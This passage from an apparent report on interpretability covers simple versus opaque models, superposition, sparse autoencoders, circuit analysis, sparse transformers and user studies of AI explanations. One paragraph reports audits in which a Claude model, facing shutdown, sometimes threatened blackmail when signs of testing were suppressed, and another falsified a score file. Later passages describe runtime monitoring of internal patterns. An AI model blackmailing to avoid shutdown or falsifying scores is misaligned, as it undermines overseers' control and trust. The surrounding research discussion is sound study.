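The guarantee also depends on losses over the whole population, which nobody can measure. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest testing indirectly, by running several standard methods on the same data. If the methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and a simple model may be worth searching for. Similar scores make it more likely that an accurate simple model exists, but they don't prove it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends the same test and lists boosted decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression among the suitable methods.

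Semenova and colleagues gradually enlarged the class of models, for instance by allowing deeper decision trees, and found the same pattern in all 52 real datasets they took from a public repository. The lowest achievable error on the training data fell at first as the class grew. After a certain point it barely changed, while the share of good models in the class shrank. Simpler models are therefore less accurate up to that point, but further complexity improves accuracy very little. The important question for users is whether the models at that point are still small enough to read.

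*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of how practitioners train models on them, and that this helps explain why simple models often match opaque ones in criminal justice, healthcare and lending. Rearrest is a plausible example, since it depends on much that court records don't contain, and a complex model can't use information missing from its data. The same reasoning suggests that simple models are less likely to match complex ones on tasks with little noise and intricate patterns, such as recognising objects in clear photographs.

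### Accuracy and understanding in two policy tasks

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured both sides of the supposed trade-off on two tasks. The first was to predict which of about 1,000 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The second was to predict which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. They assumed that the school could tutor, and the assessors inspect, only 25% of cases, so they reported precision in the top quarter as well as overall accuracy. This precision is roughly the share of the model's highest-ranked cases that really were students who failed or houses that sold for at least $645,000.

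| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (opaque) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (opaque) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression (interpretable) | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree (interpretable) | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
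| Baseline for comparison | 77% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees, which makes them hard to follow. In overall accuracy, the best opaque model beat the best interpretable one by one percentage point in each task. For choosing which houses to inspect, though, the gap was seven points, so about seven more of every 100 houses the assessors visited would be worth inspecting if they used XGBoost. The choice among interpretable models mattered as much, since the decision tree did far worse than logistic regression on the student task.

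Bell and colleagues then tested how well people understood the models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each participant saw one opaque and one interpretable model. The opaque model was a random forest, shown with or without SHAP explanations, which show how much each input contributed to one prediction. The interpretable model was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house, named the input they thought mattered most overall, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

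On the two objective tests, Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between opaque and interpretable models. But participants in both groups rated the interpretable models as more confusing, and the property workers also reported understanding them less well. (Bell and colleagues' statistics show these differences in the ratings, although their discussion says there was no difference on any of the four measures.) The decision tree did worst when people had to name the most important input. Of the 76 property workers who saw it, 30 chose one input, 24 another and 20 a third, whereas 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula agreed on one. Bell and colleagues think people tended to pick whatever was at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch.

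These results count against the idea that a model is understandable to its users merely because it belongs to an "interpretable" type. They are weaker evidence that opaque models are just as understandable. Everyone, including those who saw the random forest on its own, received a summary of which inputs mattered most overall, so they could answer the second question without following the model. Each person attempted each test only once per model, which makes moderate differences easy to miss. Some people misread the second question as asking about the individual student or house. The tests included neither XGBoost, the model with the seven-point advantage, nor any neural network. Bell and colleagues measured whether people could anticipate a model's output, not whether they could tell when it was wrong.

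### Images, sound and language

All of these comparisons use data in tables. A column headed "age" means the same thing in every row, but the 5,000th pixel of a photograph might show a dog's ear in one picture and snow in the next. So a linear formula over pixels is hard to interpret, even though its arithmetic is simple, and it usually predicts badly too.

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) base their main objection to Rudin on this difference. She holds that if a pattern is important enough for an opaque model to use, an interpretable model might find it too. They reply that for decades researchers designed features for images and language by hand, or derived them with simple general-purpose algorithms, with inadequate results. Performance improved greatly once deep networks learned their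 own features. People understand their native language very well but still cannot write down what they know in a form that lets a simple program produce coherent text.

This is a strong argument about today's methods, but decades of failure do not prove that nobody will succeed. Rudin also claims less about images than about tabular data. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and argues only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

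Crook and colleagues also dispute the argument from Rashomon sets. They say nobody has shown that these sets are large in every domain, or that large ones always contain simple models. The theorems of Semenova and colleagues address the second objection only where their conditions hold, and no one has shown that those conditions hold for images or speech. A decision tree that had to capture thousands of fine distinctions would also be unreadable, as Lipton warned. Finally, a proof that a good simple model exists doesn't show how to find it. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast as the problem grows.

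Crook and colleagues therefore propose adding development time to the trade-off. They suggest that developers of some systems can gain accuracy in a fixed time only by giving up explainability, but may improve both with more time. A fair comparison would then give each approach the same resources. If one team spends a year refining the inputs to a linear model, another should have a year to reverse-engineer an opaque one. Crook and colleagues are more hopeful than Rudin about what the second team would find. They cite tests in which some methods for producing saliency maps were sensitive to what the network had learned and others were not, so developers can at least discard the methods that fail.

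### Partly dissolving the trade-off

In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They think one would be hard to produce because accuracy has a precise definition, while the meaning of interpretability depends on the setting. But they assume for the sake of argument that the trade-off is real and ask when it forces a difficult choice. By their definition, it does so only if people cannot have both at once and neither option is clearly better overall.

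With well-structured data, the first condition often fails because a simple model is accurate enough. Grote and Buchholz think the second fails for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them by experiment, and since nobody is close to understanding how proteins fold, accurate prediction is for now the more valuable goal. The choice is therefore not difficult, but researchers still give something up, because they would like an equally accurate model that explained folding.

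Medical images are a harder case, because doctors want accurate diagnoses and also need to know when to disregard the system. For these, Grote and Buchholz point to hybrid models, such as a deep network that learns typical image parts, compares a new image with them, and shows which areas matched and how closely. Researchers have used this design to classify masses in mammograms, with accuracy that Grote and Buchholz describe as close to the state of the art. They admit that "interpretable" means something different in this case. A doctor can check whether the highlighted area resembles the typical example, but cannot work through the network's calculation of the resemblance.

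They also leave out large models trained on broad data, such as those behind chatbots, because it is unclear what accuracy means for a system that does many tasks and may have memorised some of the answers. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure either accuracy or interpretability for these models, so the trade-off between them cannot yet be measured.

For ordinary predictive systems, measurement is much easier, and Rudin has proposed making it compulsory. Her stronger proposal would forbid organisations from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. If King County's assessors had adopted XGBoost under that rule, they would have had to publish the one-point gap in accuracy. They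 would have had to publish the seven-point gap in choosing houses only if the rule also required a measure suited to the job.

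## Are larger networks harder to understand?

Most comparisons of opaque and interpretable models involve models that are tiny by current standards. The networks behind chatbots have billions of parameters, and many people assume that this makes them harder to understand. The assumption can mean any of four things:

- a larger network has more parts;
- each part is harder to understand;
- a complete account of the network costs more to produce;
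- researchers' methods work less well on it.

A larger network has more parts by definition, because its size is its number of parameters. The other three claims do not follow from this. A city's telephone directory is longer than a village's, but each entry is just as easy to read. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the insides of neural networks, similarly thinks people could translate a network into readable code that is faithful to the original, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system.

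### More features than neurons

The obvious parts of a network to study are its neurons, the units in each layer. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". The network often represents a feature as a direction in its activations, the numbers that its neurons output for a given input. With two neurons, for example, the activations are a point on a plane, and a feature can be drawn as an arrow on that plane.

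Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in very small networks that squeeze a list of feature strengths, x, into fewer numbers, h, and then try to recover the list. The network computes

h = Wx, and then y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. b is a list of adjustable numbers, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

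Two features can be placed at right angles in two dimensions, so reading one gives zero when only the other is active. Three features cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. The most even arrangement places them 120° apart, for example at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then h is (1, 0), and reading feature 2 gives (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5 instead of 0. With b at zero, ReLU turns this −0.5 into 0, but it cannot remove the errors when several features are active together.

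| Active features | Raw readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Superposition therefore works well for features that are rarely active. If each of the three is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 5% of the inputs that activate any feature activate more than one. If each is active in half of all inputs, that share rises to 57%.

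The example also suggests why single neurons are confusing. The neuron that supplies the first number in h outputs 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two. Someone who studied only that neuron would see it respond to all three.

The theory does not settle whether features overlap less as networks grow. A larger network has more neurons and so more room for features, but it may also represent more of them, and the overlap depends on which increases faster. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the overlap as slight when a network compresses its features a little and substantial when it compresses them a lot. In the version of the toy model that *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses, features can stay at right angles until they outnumber the dimensions, after which they must overlap. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks,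 but are much less sure that the toy model's neat geometry will be found there too.

### Single units in vision models

Larger networks have more capacity, which was one reason to hope that their units would be easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on nine image classifiers, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

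The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, and then judged which of two new images would activate it more. The example images were real photographs or synthetic images generated to activate the unit as much or as little as possible. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

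With real photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The models' own accuracy at classifying images ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but participants did not understand the units of the more accurate models any better. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, though most differences between models were not statistically significant. With synthetic images, participants' scores tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

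Across a 13-fold range of network size, units became neither easier nor clearly harder to understand. But the 80% figure overstates how well people understood them, because each test used the two images in the whole dataset that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, scores dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with synthetic pictures.

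A complete account of a network can also cost more as the network grows, even when its units are no harder to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that price per unit, testing a network with a million units would cost about $3.6 million.

They think larger models would be unlikely to change the result much, but that is a long extrapolation from 89 million parameters, a small number today. The method also assumes that features line up with single units, which superposition gives us reason to doubt. People may fail at the task because single units are the wrong thing to look at, rather than because the network's concepts are obscure.

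### Automatic explanations of neurons

Paying people to examine every neuron in a large network is impractical, so in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, instead. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of a neuron based on passages of text marked with the neuron's activations, for instance that the neuron responds to mentions of films and entertainment. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the neuron's score depended on how well the predictions matched the real values.

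They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary, the technique also did poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

This is evidence that one method worked less well as networks grew, but weaker evidence that the neurons themselves were harder to understand. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. Neither change altered the neurons, so the method caused at least part of the failure. People also wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

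A good score shows only that an explanation predicts when a neuron is active. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) set two stricter tests: whether the neuron responds to all text that refers to the stated concept and to no other text, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the explanations to which the method assigned the highest confidence did badly.

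Later researchers kept automating explanations but largely stopped explaining neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used language models to explain millions of features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from several models. Such features may come closer than neurons to having a single meaning each.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand. It tries to describe each set of activations as a mixture of a few features from a very long list. If h is the set of activations, a common version computes

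f = ReLU(Eh + c), and then ĥ = Df + d.

The encoder, E, estimates how strongly each feature on the list is present, and the decoder, D, uses those estimates, f, to build ĥ, an approximation of the original activations, h. The terms c and d are lists of adjustable numbers, like b in the toy model. Training makes the difference between h and ĥ small while keeping nearly all the numbers in f at zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name the feature.

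In the 120° example, an autoencoder could recover three features from two numbers. If features are usually active one at a time, the data lie along three arrows, and the autoencoder can assign one item on its list to each. But when features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, h points halfway between their arrows, at 60°. The autoencoder can describe this point as two features or as a single new one. Training rewards descriptions with few active features, so if the combination is common and the list has a spare place, the autoencoder may learn the new feature, even though the original network has no such feature.

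In 2024, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to two of the most capable language models of the time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and could change the model's behaviour by turning some of these features up or down. At OpenAI, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) covered GPT-2 and a series of increasingly large models with GPT-4's design, up to GPT-4 itself. For the GPT-4 series, the autoencoders worked on activations five-sixths of the way through the network. The measures used to score them included the number of features active at once and the reconstruction error, relative to the error from always guessing the average activations.

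These projects showed that the method can work on more than toy networks, but they didn't fully explain either model. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet even an autoencoder with room for 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model evidently stored information that the autoencoder had not separated out. An autoencoder with more features might capture more of it but would need more computing.

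Researchers' names for features can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the label "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the time that feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits the strongest examples but not the typical ones. Similarly, people in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment coped with extreme images but struggled with slightly less extreme ones.

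An autoencoder also shows only what is present in the activations at one point in the network, not how the network computed it or uses it next. In a version of their paper posted in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues still list as significant limitations that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

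### A circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters

To understand a computation, researchers look for a circuit, the set of parts and connections that carries out a particular task. Language models such as GPT-4 are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Transformers alternate between attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and blocks of ordinary neurons. Well-known circuit studies used transformers with two layers, or with about 117 million parameters.

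*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same methods to Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The paper studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the text of the right answer to its letter. On a standard set of these questions, Chinchilla picked the correct letter 68% of the time. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing among four letters would give.

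Lieberum and colleagues first calculated how much each attention head and neuron block contributed directly to the score of the correct letter, averaged over 128 questions. Of the model's 5,200 heads and blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. They then checked these 45 by activation patching. They ran the model on one question but replaced the activity of the 45 with their activity on another question that had a different correct letter. The model gave the letter for the other question almost as well as if it had been answering that question.

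The methods for locating a circuit carried over to a much larger model, and the parts that mattered most for this step were under 1% of the total. Finding out what those parts represent was harder. Some heads seemed to identify "the Nth item in a list" and copy its letter. This explained their behaviour on ordinary questions labelled A to D, but only partly explained it when the labels were random letters. Lieberum and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why the two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects overall. They deliberately left out how Chinchilla determines the correct answer.

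The study can't show whether circuits are harder to understand in larger models, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task and had no working circuit to compare. When a capability appears only in a large network, researchers have more to explain, whether or not it is hard to explain.

Later researchers built circuits from autoencoder features instead of whole heads and blocks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues review this work in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). One team needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Another traced circuits for various behaviours in commercial models, but had to analyse one prompt at a time to get clean results, and could not fully explain why attention heads attended where they did. Gao and colleagues add that circuits built this way may partly reflect the chosen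 features rather than the model's own mechanism.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks to be easier to understand from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron that can connect to only a few others can't easily mix unrelated concepts.

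Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, another program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, testing each circuit by freezing each part of the model outside it at that part's average activity. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks, and capability by the model's error in predicting code.

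Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string.

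Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The sparse model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Extra text lowers the average, so a long nested list can score lower than a short flat one. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, while one in 10 tokens averages 0.1. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. The researchers also got the sparse model to add an extra closing bracket by placing an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment.

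These predictions are better evidence of understanding than a plausible description, because they could have turned out wrong. They were also about the whole model, not just the part the researchers had isolated.

Gao and colleagues varied the total number of weights in a model and the number that were not zero. When the total was fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, which made them easier to interpret, but they made worse predictions. When the number of nonzero weights was fixed, increasing the total improved both interpretability and predictions. Spreading 100,000 connections across 10,000 neurons instead of 1,000, for example, reduces the average per neuron from 100 to 10 and gives training far more possible connections to choose from.

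This is the clearest evidence that a larger network can be easier to understand, but it comes from sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. Enlarging a dense network, as developers usually do, adds weights that are nearly all nonzero. Gao and colleagues report that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and that is a small fraction of the number in a current chatbot.

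The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as dense models of similar capability. Rudin argued that interpretable models often match opaque ones on structured data, but for a sparse model to match a dense one takes more computing than most developers would accept. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement, but think sparse models will probably never come close to dense ones in efficiency, and that developers therefore could not use the method to build interpretable frontier models.

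They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect. They also hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and see which kinds of circuit also appear in dense models.

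The results have other limits. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In the harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several parts of the network that also did other work. The researchers accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

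*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the approach from circuits to single weights. It covered one of Gao and colleagues' models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model with about 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted on their own, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. However, all the networks compared were small.

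### Words inside a large model

Researchers have recently made more progress with the largest models by looking for a readable part of the activity than by trying to explain all of it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for internal activity that makes a model more likely to produce a given word later.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. It averages these effects over 1,000 texts to capture a general tendency rather than a peculiarity of one text. Multiplying any set of activations by the average effect, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The few highest-scoring words roughly describe the activity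 at that point.

The words often appear in neither the input nor the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such replacements are useful because they show that the model was using the pattern, while a word that only appeared on the list could have been a by-product of a calculation elsewhere.

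But the lens covers only part of what the model does. The patterns it finds hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the basic method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

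Anthropic has used the lens to audit its own models. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but did not use it. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model falsified a score file. These few cases cannot establish how often the lens would miss such behaviour or raise a false alarm. Anthropic calls the lens an imperfect tool and has released code so that others can try it on models with public weights.

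The method therefore does work on large commercial models. To find out whether size makes the words clearer, researchers would have to compare models of different sizes by a common measure. (Whether a larger model's written reasoning is a less faithful guide to its calculations is another question, because that text is part of the output.)

### Does interpretability fall and then rise?

Olah has suggested that models may not become steadily easier or harder to interpret as they become more capable. In Hubinger's account, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and easier for people to recognise. Beyond roughly human-level performance, interpretability falls again, because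 the models' concepts are still crisp but are no longer ones that people have. Olah's evidence for the rise in interpretability included GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate image classifier.

He later asked people not to take the idea too seriously, in a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* He writes that he drew the graph for a talk in about 2017 and meant it as a "vague intuition". He still thinks that in some cases models become harder to understand and then easier, but says his observations are neither rigorous nor systematic.

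Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test, and it found no rise in interpretability from GoogLeNet onwards. It did not include AlexNet, so it does not test Olah's original comparison. For language models, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who worked on the Chinchilla study, doubts that the dip exists. He points out that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, which he says is the opposite of what happens with images. The post's author replied that he had assumed language models were not past the dip yet. That could be true, but the graph does not show where the rise should begin, so he could give the same reply however large the models became. Olah thinks superposition is the main cause of difficulty in language models, and that vision models are quite different.

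Gao and colleagues found that larger sparse models were clearer, but only when they limited the number of connections, which ordinary training does not do. The Jacobian lens finds abstract and recognisable concepts in very capable models, as Olah would predict. But the lens describes all activity in words from the model's vocabulary, so it could hardly find anything else. If a model had developed concepts that people have no words for, the lens would miss them or give them the nearest available label. Short written explanations of neurons have the same limitation, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2023. These methods might therefore detect the rise in interpretability that Olah expects, but they are poorly suited to detecting the fall after it.

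### What an operator could use

Zimmermann and colleagues distinguish their field, which studies how a network processes information, from work on explaining particular decisions to end users. A researcher can spend a day on a circuit that chooses between two quotation marks, running the network hundreds of times with different parts switched off. A doctor reading a scan has a few minutes and usually no access to the activations, and needs to know whether the network is right about this patient.

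Researchers' findings could still help operators indirectly. The bracket-counting circuit, for example, gives programmers a reason to check the closing brackets on long nested lists. Any programmer could use this warning without knowing about attention heads, and because it applies to particular cases, it could improve calibration where an overall accuracy figure could not. A dense model has the same weakness, which suggests that a small, readable network can sometimes reveal the faults of a less readable one. But an operator would need many such warnings, and researchers have extracted only a few, from models far simpler than those that hospitals or armed forces would use.

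A more direct possibility is for a developer to monitor the network as it runs and alert the operator whenever the pattern for "manipulation" appears. Before relying on the alert, the operator would need to know how often it goes off when the output is bad and how often when the output is fine, since frequent false alarms are a common reason people stop using automation. A developer can measure those rates without understanding the rest of the network. Only experiments with people can establish whether the alert improves operators' decisions, because that depends on how they respond to it.

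## Do explanations help people tell right AI advice from wrong?

An explanation improves decisions only if it makes people more likely to accept right advice or to reject wrong advice, and the gain on one outweighs any loss on the other. In several large experiments, explanations failed to do this, and some made people follow wrong advice more often. Explanations did help people catch errors when they made checking an answer much quicker than working it out.

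### The comparison that isolates the explanation

In the usual experiment, people judge each case before and after seeing the model's advice, or see the case and the advice together. The experimenter decides at random whether the advice comes with an explanation, then measures the explanation's effect by comparing the judgments of people who saw it with those of people who saw the same advice without it. If one group also sees the model's confidence, the other group must see it too.

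A study that compares people who got AI advice with an explanation to people who got no AI help can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tabulated eight earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In one, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone scored 87.0%. In all eight, the model would have done better without the person. When a model is that much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them defer to it raises their score.

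Experiments are more informative when they use tasks on which people and the model are about equally accurate, and when they score right and wrong advice separately. Suppose a model is right in 84% of cases. An explanation that raises people's accuracy by 2 points when the model is right, and lowers it by 10.5 points when the model is wrong, leaves their overall accuracy unchanged, so an experimenter who looked only at the total would miss both effects.

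### When person and model are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments this way. In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers or of books, was mostly positive or negative. The model judged 42 of the 50 correctly (84%), and people in pilot tests scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. The third task was 20 reasoning questions like those US law schools use for admission, on which the model scored 65% and people 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people through an online marketplace for small jobs, which left about 100 in each group after screening. Participants in the review tasks earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so they could not earn it by blindly following the model.

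The comparison group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases chosen either by one of the researchers or by LIME, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each word contributed to the output. For the law questions, it was a short argument for the recommended answer, either based on a preparation book or written by a researcher.

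Every group with AI help was more accurate than either people or the model alone, but no kind of explanation significantly improved on showing the model's confidence in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the model 84%, and people who saw its recommendation and confidence 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, it raised their accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people found it easy to judge the reviews that the model got wrong. Participants found out after each answer whether they had been right, so they could notice the model's obvious mistakes and learn to rely on it less.

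The researchers also tried to make people more sceptical when the model was more likely to be wrong. For the 25 reviews on which the model was least confident, the interface highlighted evidence for both the model's answer and the opposite one. Seven of the model's eight mistakes were among these reviews. People agreed with the model less often on them, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The model was right about 18 of the 25, so someone who became more sceptical of all of them would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

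Better explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy on the beer reviews either, although 53% of participants who saw the researcher's highlights found them useful, compared with 38% of those who saw the automatic ones.

### When people can read the whole model

LIME only approximates what a model does, so its explanations may have failed because they misdescribed the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) removed that possibility in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by giving people a model simple enough to read in full. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The simpler version started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other version used eight inputs instead of two.

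In the first experiment, 1,250 people either had no model or saw one that used two or eight inputs, with its formula visible or hidden. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment in the test, so the groups with a model differed almost entirely in how it was presented. For each apartment, people with a model first guessed its prediction, then saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

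People who could see the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so by the usual test of understanding, it was the most interpretable model. However, on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of an eight-input model whose formula was hidden. They would have done better to follow the two-input model more closely, because its estimates were on average more accurate than theirs.

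The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although a one-bedroom apartment has little use for them. People who could see the formula, and therefore the cause of the error, stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented this apartment, so it has no true price to compare with people's estimates. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people's estimates differed from the model's predictions by similar amounts whether or not they saw a formula. But in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, people who saw a formula made larger errors relative to the actual sale price.

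The next three experiments looked for the cause:

- In the second, 750 people saw prices at a tenth of the original level, closer to those in the rest of the country. The results were much the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the reason.
- In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and revised their estimates afterwards. A visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting errors.
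- In the fourth, 800 people gave estimates without first guessing the model's prediction. Those who saw the formula again corrected it less, unless a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

These results are strong evidence that a faithful explanation is not enough to help people tell right advice from wrong, because nothing is more faithful than the formula itself. Someone looking for a model's weaknesses can still learn a lot from its formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it to design the odd apartments, since they could see that it overvalued bathrooms. But someone pricing a series of apartments may not stop to ask where the model would fail.

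### When an answer is cheap to check

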